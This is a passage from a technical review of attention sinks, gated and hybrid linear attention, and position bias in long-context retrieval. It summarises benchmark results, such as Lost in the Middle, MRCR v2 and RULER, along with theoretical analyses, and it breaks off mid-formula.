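A learned sink term doesn't always replace the first token as the sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that BOS still attracts a lot of attention in gpt-oss-20b, particularly in the middle layers. The paper's proposed explanation is that a head can use BOS to add a constant vector to its output, but can't use the learned term this way because it has no value vector.

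Attention to BOS in this model also rises and falls from layer to layer. The model alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers that can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. In a long text, most positions in the windowed layers can't attend to BOS, so they can't use it as a sink. The learned term is probably most useful in those layers.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) compares models with and without a sink term like the one in gpt-oss. The term absorbed most of the sink's attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. Perplexity did not clearly or consistently improve, so the developer, MiniMax, left the term out of its final design.

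A developer can also train a model with a dedicated sink token, a placeholder at the start of every training text, as Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2023. Unlike the number b, the placeholder has a key and a value in every head, so its score can vary with the query and its value can supply a constant vector. But the attention weights still sum to one, so the sink only moves to the placeholder. The model may also come to depend on the placeholder, as Barbero and colleagues found with BOS when they removed it from a model that had always seen it in training.

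### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left the softmax unchanged and added a gate after it. The head first averages the values as usual, and the gate then scales the result before the output matrix maps it back to the residual stream:

o′ᵢ = oᵢ ⊙ σ(xᵢW)

Here oᵢ is the head's usual output, xᵢ is the normalised vector at the current position, W is a learned matrix and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If an entry of xᵢW is −4, the gate lets through only 1.8% of the corresponding output. The attention weights still sum to one, but when the gate is nearly closed, their distribution has little effect on the output. The head therefore doesn't need a token with a short value vector.

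Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants of a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token. The table shows the variants for which they measured sinks. The largest activation is averaged over layers, and attention to the first token is averaged over heads and layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
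|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 0.467 | 6.026 |
| On the output, one value per entry | 0.116 | 94 | 0.048 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one value per head | 0.172 | 98 | 0.073 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 0.301 | 5.801 |
| On each token's value vector | 0.221 | 125 | 0.297 | 5.820 |
| On the output, same for every input | 0.335 | 471 | 0.364 | 5.917 |
| On the output, always between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 892 | 0.451 | 5.900 |

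The best gate reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate's average value was 0.116, so it was nearly closed most of the time.

Placing the gate after the value projection, before the head averages the values, cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125. Attention to the first token fell by more than a third, to 0.297, though Qiu and colleagues describe it as not reduced. The result still supports Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks don't require massive activations.

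The difference probably arises because the two gates take different inputs. A value gate depends on the token being attended to, so its setting is the same for every later query, whereas an output gate depends on the querying token and can close at one position and open at the next. With only a value gate, a head that should contribute nothing at some positions still needs to attend to a token with a short value vector.

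The gate's benefits don't all come from removing the sink. The gate that stays between 0.5 and 1 can't close and left first-token attention almost unchanged, but it still produced nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to non-linearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices act like a single linear map of limited rank, and a gate between them allows more complex functions.

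Extra parameters can't explain the improvement from gating. A gate with one value per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and lowers perplexity to 5.792. When Qiu and colleagues gave the model four more experts, which added 400 million parameters, perplexity fell only to 5.964. The best gate also raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%, and increased running time by less than 2%.

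### Training stability and longer texts

Gated models can also train at higher learning rates. Qiu and colleagues trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. When they doubled the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008, perplexity rose from 7.421 to 9.195 without a gate, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with one. The ungated model failed to train in a run on a trillion tokens at the higher rate.

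They suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors. Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Between 1,024 and 2,048 it can represent only multiples of 8, so adding 1 to an activation near 1,053 has no effect. Near 94 it can represent multiples of 0.5. In another experiment, normalising each block's output, which keeps large values out of the residual stream, also let the ungated 48-layer model train at the higher rate, which fits this explanation.

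Qiu and colleagues trained models to handle 32,000 tokens, both with and without a gate. They then extended the limit to 128,000 using YaRN, which changes how RoPE rotates queries and keys. The table gives the models' scores on RULER, a set of long-context tests.

| Text length | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.9 | 72.9 |
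| 64,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 tokens, after YaRN | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the YaRN extension, the two models were almost equally good, so the sink did little visible harm at lengths the model had trained on. The gated model did much better only after the extension, even on texts of the same length. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the ungated model relies on its sink to balance attention, and that the sink adapts poorly when the rotations change, but they acknowledge having no rigorous explanation.

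### Replacing softmax in most layers

Linear attention removes the softmax. Each head keeps a matrix of fixed size, updates it with every new token and multiplies it by the query to get an output. No weights have to sum to one, so these layers don't need a sink. Unlike a KV cache, the matrix doesn't grow with the text, but it can hold only a limited amount of information.

*One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) gives the update used in one such layer, Gated DeltaNet:

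S̄ₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁

Sₜ = S̄ₜ + βₜ(vₜ − S̄ₜkₜ)kₜᵀ

The factor αₜ makes old information fade, and βₜ controls how strongly the layer writes the new value. The term in brackets, known as the delta rule, is the difference between the new value and what the matrix currently returns for that key. Suppose the matrix returns 5 for a key of length 1 and the new value is 8. Adding 8 would make it return 13. With α and β both equal to 1, the delta rule adds only the difference of 3, so the matrix returns 8. Kimi Delta Attention works the same way but has a separate fading factor for each dimension of the key.

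Hybrid models combine linear layers with a smaller number of ordinary attention layers, which can still look up individual tokens directly.

### A small comparison of three designs

In a September 2026 pilot, Rizwan and colleagues compared ordinary softmax attention, gated softmax attention and hybrid stacks, using models of about a million parameters and tests of at most 768 tokens.

The gate reduced the largest activation by 52%, from 74.9 to 36.2. Attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, a drop much smaller than the variation between training runs. The average gate value was 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, so the gate had not learned to close. The result is therefore weak evidence against Qiu and colleagues' finding, as Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge.

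They also asked the models to find a value that could appear anywhere in the text. The table shows recall in the last quarter of the text minus recall in the first, in percentage points.

| Text length | Softmax | Softmax with gate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | −10.9 | −15.9 |
| 192 tokens | +6.4 | −6.6 |
| 384 tokens | +1.0 | +10.3 |
| 768 tokens | +15.2 | +0.2 |

At 768 tokens, the gate cut the gap from 15.2 points to 0.2, but at 96 and 384 tokens the gated model had the larger gap. Despite the small gap at 768 tokens, the gated model used the text unevenly, with recall of about 36% in the first and last quarters but only 26% in the second. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which describes gated recall as climbing from about 22% near the start to 50% near the end.

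Overall recall was also low. Each text contained four values, so a model could score 25% by picking one at random. At 768 tokens, the softmax model scored 26.3% and the gated model 31.8%.

The two hybrid stacks scored 10% or less at every length, close to the 8.3% expected from random guessing. Rizwan and colleagues left the delta rule out of their linear layers and blame the failure on this omission. Their results therefore can't show whether a hybrid with the delta rule reads long texts more evenly.

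### Massive activations in hybrid models

The full-attention layers of a hybrid can still have sinks. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, examined hybrids with five kinds of linear layer, in which one layer in twelve used full attention. Activations at the sink token nearly always peaked just before a full-attention layer.

In one hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, layer 11 wrote a single large value to a token. The token became a sink in layer 12, and layer 12 then mostly cancelled the value by adding one of the opposite sign. Large values lasted longer in models with more full-attention layers. When one layer in three used full attention, the values often stayed high from one full-attention layer to the next.

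To test whether full attention causes the peaks, Su and colleagues trained models with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late depth. The peak always formed just before that layer. This is strong evidence that the peaks depend on where full attention occurs, not on a particular depth. The pattern also appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters.

Gates on the full-attention layers made the peaks much smaller but did not eliminate them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has such gates, still shows the pattern. Removing the gates from the linear layers increased the peaks only moderately.

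Su and colleagues then deleted the four largest values in the first token's vector before each full-attention layer. Across six hybrid models, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. The drop was small on questions about everyday physical reasoning but very large on retrieval, where the score on one test fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. In further tests on two of the models, deleting four random values had little effect. Deleting the largest values still did harm when normalisation kept its original divisor, so the damage doesn't come only from rescaling the other values.

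The opposite change, keeping the large values high between full-attention layers, raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3% to 37.1%. The method requires first running the model normally on the same input, which adds computation.

### Why developers want fewer outliers

Large activations make it harder to run models at low precision. Quantisation saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits, and the numbers in a group usually share one scale. An 8-bit format might have whole-number levels from −127 to 127. If the largest activation in the group is 1,053, the levels are about 8.3 apart, and values between about −4 and 4 round to zero. If the largest is 94, the levels are about 0.74 apart, so a value of 1 does not round to zero.

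The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists low-precision deployment as one reason for the recent interest in removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier example, *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko et al., 2023), which used gates to remove outliers from BERT and image models. But a developer who only needs smaller activations can keep the sink and add normalisation after each block, as Sun and colleagues did.

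The open gpt-oss models also use low precision, but for their weights rather than their activations. OpenAI stores most of these weights at 4.25 bits each, which lets the larger model fit on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. This saving therefore doesn't show that the learned sink term makes quantisation easier.

Another reason to change attention is to shrink the KV cache for long texts. Rizwan and colleagues estimate that the cache of Kimi K3, a hybrid from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 24 GiB at a million tokens, while an ordinary cache for a model of the same depth would need about 2,580 GiB. They had to assume two of the dimensions used in the estimate.

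Most of this saving comes from compressing the keys and values in K3's full-attention layers. By the same estimate, each of these layers needs 1 GiB, so a model with 93 of them would need 93 GiB. The linear layers therefore reduce the cache only about fourfold.

### Designs in released models

Several leading open models already use these designs. Like gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink term in each head, according to summaries by jianboma and by haiqwa, in *The Big Picture*. DeepSeek-V4 compresses groups of earlier tokens into blocks, and haiqwa explains that the sink term lets a head largely ignore irrelevant blocks.

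Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one gated full-attention layer. According to Kimi's announcement, the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 is built on Kimi Delta Attention. Raschka counts 69 such layers and 24 gated full-attention layers in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear-attention layers but uses gated sparse attention in the other 24.

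Rizwan and colleagues note that Moonshot's report gives benchmark scores for K3 at up to a million tokens but no measurements of its sinks. They have set thresholds in advance for a test of the released weights. They will count the sink problem as solved if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every context length, and as unsolved if it gets more than 20% at any length.

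## How retrieval varies with position in the context

Researchers test for position bias by moving a fact through a long text and recording how often the model answers correctly at each position.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran two such tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-1.3 and two open models, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3 with both a standard and a longer context window.

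The first test imitates a search engine that passes its results to a language model. It uses 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. With each question, the model received 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens, only one of which contained the answer. The others, called distractors, were the passages that a search system had ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. Liu and colleagues varied the position of the passage with the answer and counted a reply as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

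The table shows accuracy with 20 passages, by the position of the passage containing the answer. The last two columns show accuracy when the model was given no passages and when it was given only the one containing the answer.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 88.3% |
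| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% | 81.9% |

"Lost in the Middle" is known for its U-shaped accuracy curve, but the curve differs a lot between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy falls by 22 points when the answer moves from the first passage to the tenth, while Claude's and MPT's vary by less than five points across positions. LongChat's accuracy hardly recovers when the answer is near the end, so its curve is closer to a downward slope.

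When the answer was in the tenth or fifteenth passage, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no passages. With 30 passages, the version with a longer context window fell below its no-passage score at all five inner positions tested. No other model fell below its own no-passage score. The models were prompted to use only the search results, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may have left out answers it could give without passages, or taken wrong answers from the distractors. The comparison therefore shows that adding passages can lower accuracy, but it does not show that the model completely ignores the middle of the context.

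Liu and colleagues tested two other explanations for the dip. The first was that the distractors were too similar to the right passage. When they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, all the models improved, but their accuracy still depended on position. The second was that models might treat the first search result as the best. Shuffling the distractors and stating in the prompt that the order was random slightly lowered accuracy at the start and raised it elsewhere, but the dip remained. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-4 had higher accuracy but showed the same pattern.

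Their second test requires almost no understanding of language. The model receives a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, each a key and a value, and has to return the value for a given key. Both versions of Claude were almost perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT did worst when the requested pair was in the middle of the list, and the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% in its worst case with 300 pairs.

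When the right pair was near the start of a list of 140, LongChat often wrote code to look up the key instead of giving its value. A low score at one position therefore doesn't always mean that the model couldn't find the information there.

### Separating length from position

A longer input can lower accuracy even if the needed fact stays in the best position. The results for the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo make it possible to separate the two effects:

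| Number of passages | Answer in the first | Answer in the middle | Answer in the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

This model scored 88.6% when given only the passage containing the answer. Adding nine distractor passages after it lowered the score by almost 12 points. The passage with the answer was still first, so the drop comes from the extra text rather than the answer's position.

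Going from 10 to 30 passages lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points when the answer was first and 10.1 points when it was in the middle. When the answer was last, accuracy rose slightly. The average over the three positions fell by about four points, from 66.8% to 62.7%, which understates the loss in the middle.

### What different tests measure

In the simplest long-context test, the model must retrieve one sentence, the "needle", from a large amount of unrelated text. The question usually repeats words from the needle, so the model can find it by matching those words. The key-value test is an extreme case because the model needs only an exact match. In a 2026 comparison of long-context models, CodingFleet likens single-needle tests to using a search bar.

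Other tests include several similar needles. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) describes MRCR v2, a test from OpenAI that places several requests in the same format, with their responses, in a long text. The model has to reproduce the response to a particular one, such as the third. Suppose a text contains eight requests for a story about a lighthouse. A model that always finds a lighthouse story but can't tell which is the third could score 100% with a single needle, but would choose correctly here only one time in eight.

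A third kind of test, such as *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025), avoids shared words between the question and the answer. If a text mentions that Ana's flat overlooks the Eiffel Tower, a model asked which character lives in Paris has no word to match. It has to connect the tower with the city as it searches.

The hardest tests require facts from several places. In GraphWalks, for example, the model has to follow links between points, which are given in a long list. If a question needs three facts and the model finds each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three only 73% of the time. The evidence for such a question also has no single position in the context. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) studies questions of this kind.

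Claude-1.3 was better at finding an exact match in a long text than at answering questions from a shorter one. It was almost perfect at retrieving values from 300 key-value pairs, or about 15,000 tokens. With 30 Wikipedia passages, less than a third as much text, it answered only 55% to 60% of the questions correctly. It scored 76% when given only the right passage, so the distractors lowered its accuracy by 16 to 21 points.

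### How the pattern changes as the window fills

Some later benchmarks found no dip in the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that studies with a clear dip had used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while one that found none had used about 100,000. They suspected that the dip depended mainly on how much of the context window the input filled.

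The experiments covered six open models. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2-27B have context windows of about 8,000 tokens, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen-2.5-32B have 32,000, and Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have 128,000. Irrelevant text padded the inputs to between 6% and 100% of each model's window, with the relevant facts at the start, in the middle or at the end.

The facts came from four sets of 100 short puzzles about rooms, logical rules, objects in boxes and comparisons between people. Each puzzle had two yes-or-no questions. For example, a text might state that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to work out from the two facts.

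Veseli and colleagues compared accuracy at the start (F), middle (M) and end (L) of the input:

primacy = F − M

recency = L − M

dip = (F − M) + (L − M) if F and L are both above M, otherwise 0

If accuracy is 90% at the start, 70% in the middle and 95% at the end, primacy is 20 points, recency is 25 and the dip is 45. If accuracy at the start then falls to 60% and the rest stays the same, the dip is 0 even though accuracy now varies more across positions. A dip of 0 therefore doesn't mean that position has no effect.

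Averaged over the models and puzzles in the experiments, the dip in accuracy for facts in the middle was largest when the input filled about 25% of the context window for reasoning and about 38% for retrieval. The dip shrank sharply once the input filled more than half the window. The advantage of facts near the end grew until about that point and then levelled off, while the advantage of facts near the start faded. When the window was completely full, Llama-3-70B reasoned best with facts at the end and worst with facts at the start.

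The same trend appeared with 100 factual questions and real Wikipedia pages, so the puzzles' artificial wording doesn't explain it. However, the main tests used only three positions, too few to show where in the text accuracy begins to fall. The formula can also exaggerate small dips, because chance differences can push the result above zero but never below it.

*HELMET* (2024) tests retrieval by placing a fact at six evenly spaced depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. Some Llama models still favoured the start.

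The older GPT-3.5-Turbo results don't fit so well. Twenty passages came to about 2,950 tokens, which is roughly 72% of the standard window and 18% of the longer one. Both versions had a deep dip, and their scores differed by at most 0.3 points at every position, although the dip should have been much weaker in the standard version if the share of the window determined the pattern. This may be because the official limit doesn't reflect the text lengths on which OpenAI trained the standard version. The share of the window may be only a rough measure of how an input's length compares with the lengths of a model's training texts.

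Veseli and colleagues also examined how retrieving facts affects reasoning. When a model answered the retrieval question correctly, it answered the reasoning question correctly 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 35% to 52% when it got the retrieval question wrong. The position of the facts also mattered much less after successful retrieval. The researchers conclude that position bias in reasoning comes largely from failures to find the facts.

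This is plausible, but a tendency to answer "no" could produce part of the link. In the paper's overview of the puzzles, both questions in each example have the same correct answer, so a model that answers "no" whenever it can't find the facts would get both right or both wrong. This could explain why Llama-3.3-70B, after failing at retrieval, answered only 15% of the reasoning questions about logical rules correctly, when guessing would give about 50%.

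### Differences between models and languages

Liu and colleagues found that the pattern varied even within one family of models. With 20 passages, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 retrieved information best from the end of the input only, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions retrieved it best from both ends.

Fine-tuning reduced the bias in some models but not in others. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the gap between the best and worst positions was about 20 points in the base model and 10 in the chat model. Fine-tuning made little difference in the 70-billion-parameter version. In MPT-30B, instruction tuning reduced the gap from nearly 10 points to about 4.

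Models can have different positional preferences even when the text is very short. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position in a ten-word window contributed to a model's prediction of the next word. They moved the window through eight texts so that every word they counted appeared at all ten positions, which meant that differences between positions couldn't come from the words themselves.

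Rahimi and colleagues measured how much the words at each position contribute to next-word prediction in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. All four models relied most on the latest words. If every position contributed equally, the first two words would supply 20% of the total. They supplied more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, but their share was consistently low in Phi-2. Scrambling the words of a text barely changed these patterns, so they come from the models rather than from sentence structure. A word's contribution to next-word prediction is different from accuracy on a question, so these results can't be used to predict how well a model will retrieve a fact.

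Less evidence exists on how position effects differ between languages. Rahimi and colleagues cite *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (Menschikov et al., 2025), a study of multilingual models whose subtitle refers to both model-specific and language-specific position effects. Liu, Veseli and their colleagues tested models on English text, so their curves may not apply to other languages.

### Position in practical retrieval systems

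Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Developers might hope to improve accuracy by putting the best passages where the model uses them most effectively. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three sets of factual questions.

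The first, controlled test used one passage that contained the answer and four that were unlikely to mislead the model. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 80.8% with the right passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last. This is the familiar U shape, but the gap between the best and worst positions is less than four points.

Real search results also contain more misleading passages. To measure how misleading a passage is, Cuconasu and colleagues told a model to answer from that passage or reply that it contained no answer:

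distracting effect = 1 − P(the model replies that there is no answer)

They called an irrelevant passage a hard distractor if this value was above 0.8. When they moved a hard distractor through a list of harmless passages, its effect also followed a U shape, at 36% to 44% at the start or end of the list and 28% to 34% in between. Positions that help a model use the right passage therefore also make a hard distractor more harmful.

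Adding a hard distractor affected Qwen's accuracy more than changing the distractor's position did. Placing one in the middle of the five passages lowered accuracy by about six points on average. Moving it to the end lowered accuracy by only about one more point on average, and raised it slightly when the correct passage was fourth.

In practice, the top search results often contain both useful and misleading passages. With search systems that compare passages by meaning, more than 60% of the questions had at least one highly misleading passage (a "hard distractor") among the first ten results. More accurate search systems found more of the right passages but also more misleading ones.

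Cuconasu and colleagues then put the top five search results in several orders. One placed the highest-ranked passages where the controlled test had shown the best accuracy, and another placed them where distractors had done the least harm.

| Model | Random order | Ordered for best accuracy | Ordered for least distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
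| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

Neither method was significantly better than a random order. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that moving the top results to a favoured position promotes distractors along with the right passages. This fits their results, but the short lists probably also contributed. Even the controlled test showed only a small effect with five passages, so a better order could help only a little. The result doesn't rule out a larger benefit in prompts with dozens of passages, such as those in which GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more than 20 points.

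Longer lists of retrieved passages may not be worth using. In a test with real search results, Liu and colleagues found that giving a model 50 passages instead of 20 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. The longer lists contained more of the relevant passages, but the models made little use of the additional ones.

### Scores of the newest models

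Developers now sell models with context windows of a million tokens, and several have used MRCR v2 to test them. CodingFleet reproduces scores with eight similar needles from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5:

| Text length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% |
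| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% |

These figures show how accuracy changes with length, not with the position of the needle. The needles GPT-5.4 missed might have been in the middle of the context, near the start or spread throughout. *Long Context Benchmarks* adds that the earlier GPT-5.2 seemed to avoid this decline only because its context window, and so its curve, ended at 256,000 tokens.

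More recent models do much better. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on the eight-needle test with texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with texts of 512,000 to one million tokens. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, announced in November 2026, scored 95.2% on GraphWalks with 256,000 to one million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*.

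Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no needle test. Its only long-context test is ProgramBench, in which the model rebuilds a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. Each task has five rounds, each with a fresh limit of up to a million tokens. The rebuilt programs passed 83% of the hidden checks after one round and 93% after five. These results depend on programming skill as well as on using long contexts. An earlier Anthropic system card included sections on MRCR v2 and GraphWalks.

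Scores for the same test can also be hard to compare. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* gives that model 76% on MRCR v2 at a million tokens. CodingFleet's table gives the later Claude Opus 4.7 only 32.2% with texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. The drop may reflect different settings, such as the number of needles or how long the model could reason before it answered.

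None of these scores for newer models is broken down by position. A high average limits how large a dip can be, but it still allows a substantial one in a small part of the text. GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. If the needles it had to find were spread evenly through those texts, and all of its lost score came from needles in one tenth of the text, its score there would be 63%.

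GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on that test, with no dip at any position, using texts that fill about a quarter to half of a million-token window. Veseli and colleagues found the largest dips in older models in this range. The score is good evidence that position no longer prevents this model from finding and telling apart eight similar needles at those lengths, but it doesn't show that the model would do equally well if the question shared no words with the answer.

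## Why information in the middle is used less

Some researchers trace the dip in the middle to the transformer's structure, because the causal mask favours early tokens and the residual stream favours the latest ones. Others trace it to training, because a model learns to retrieve from the positions that its training tasks reward. Both explanations can be true, but if training rewarded every position equally, the dip should remain under the first and disappear under the second.

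### Counting paths

A model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so an earlier token affects the prediction only if its information reaches that position. With four tokens and two attention layers, information from position 1 can reach position 4 by four routes, because after the first layer it can be at position 1, 2, 3 or 4. The causal mask lets information move only forwards, so position 2 has three routes, position 3 has two and position 4 has one.

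Suppose attention is uniform, so that position 4 gives each token a weight of 1/4, position 3 gives each visible token 1/3, and so on. Position 1 then contributes

¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 0.521

to the final vector at position 4. Positions 2, 3 and 4 contribute 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. The latest token contributes least, although it is often the most useful for predicting the next word.

This calculation leaves out the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. If half of each layer's output is its unchanged input, the contributions become 0.255, 0.193, 0.161 and 0.391, which is already a U shape. The result depends on the number of layers and on how much of each layer's output comes from attention:

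| Layers | Share from attention | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.459 |

With ten layers, the U-shaped curve disappears and the first token dominates if attention supplies 50% of each layer's output. The curve returns when attention supplies only 10%. Two layers at 50% and ten layers at 10% give similar results because attention's shares add up to 100% in both cases.

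The number of routes grows quickly with depth. For L layers and a distance of x tokens, there are C(L − 1 + x, x) routes, which is the number of ways to choose x things from L − 1 + x. With ten layers, position 1 has 220 routes to position 4, while position 4 has only one route to itself. Lee explains that researchers use the same kind of count to limit how strongly one node can affect another in graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph.

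### Collapse onto the first token

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the drift towards the first token doesn't require uniform attention. They study networks with causal attention and one head per layer, without residual connections, feed-forward blocks or normalisation. They also assume that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size and that the combined effect of the value matrices doesn't grow without limit.

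Under these assumptions, attention scores stay within a fixed range, so softmax gives every visible token a weight of at least some ε > 0. Position 1 attends only to itself and so keeps its influence, while every other position passes at least a fraction ε of its influence to position 1 in each layer. After L layers, at most (1 − ε)ᴸ of the influence still comes from other positions, and this bound approaches zero as layers are added.

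The collapse can be very slow. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the minimum weight ε can be at most 0.001, because the last position's weights have to sum to one. The bound then still allows 90% of the influence to come from positions other than the first after 100 layers. A sink gives the first token far more than the minimum weight, so it could make the collapse much faster.

The theorem extends to other masks. Under a sliding-window mask, where each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, influence still collapses onto the first token of the whole text, but more slowly. Under a prefix mask, where the first K tokens can all attend to one another, those K tokens share the influence. Gu and colleagues saw sinks on the same tokens under both masks. This suggests a link, but a sink is a large attention weight within one layer, while the theorem concerns the combined effect of many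 layers.

### How distance enters

Position encodings can work against this drift. The simplest example is ALiBi, which lowers each attention score by a fixed amount m for every token of distance. The weight in a single layer then falls as e^(−mx), while the number of routes rises with x. Wu and colleagues show that, up to constant factors, the influence of a token x positions back is

C(L − 1 + x, x) · e^(−mx)

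This peaks about (L − 1)/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back. In a network with 32 layers, the peak is 48 tokens back if m is 0.5 and 295 tokens back if m is 0.1. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end.

RoPE has no explicit penalty for distance, but its rotations can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues analyse the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions, because earlier work suggests that models rely mostly on slow pairs. They assume that a query and key start out pointing in nearly the same direction, and that the pair makes less than half a turn over the whole text. The attention weight then falls roughly as e^(−cx²θ²), where x is the distance in tokens, θ is the rotation per token and c is a positive constant.

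The slowest pair turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. If c is 1, a token 1,000 positions back loses only 1% of its weight, and a token 10,000 positions back loses 63%. This favours recent tokens far less than ALiBi does. With 32 layers, the combined influence would peak about 39,000 tokens back. That is further than the longest text the formula covers, so influence would rise all the way back to the first token.

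Both formulas have a single peak, so influence would be highest at one distance and fall off on either side instead of forming a U-shaped curve. The balance between the mask and distance can explain a preference for the start or for the end, but this version of the theory needs another factor to explain both at once.

Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on inputs with eight items, each followed by its label. Each input ended with a query from the same class as one of the items, and the network had to give that item's label. To measure position bias, they placed identical items at two positions and compared accuracy when the first counted as correct with accuracy when the second did.

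When the matching item was equally likely to be at any of the eight positions during training, deeper networks relied more on early positions, whichever position encoding they used. ALiBi and RoPE both weakened this preference, and ALiBi weakened it more. The results did not show a U-shaped pattern, in which the first and last positions are used more than the middle ones.

When the matching item was always either first or last in training, two-layer networks with RoPE or with sine and cosine encodings learned a U-shaped pattern, doing well at both ends and worse in between. With the causal mask and no position encoding, the network learned to favour the first position but not the last, so the mask doesn't act as a general position encoding.

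### Adding the residual stream

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, start from the fact that real models don't collapse onto the first token as the attention-only theory predicts. They describe each layer as a mixture:

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

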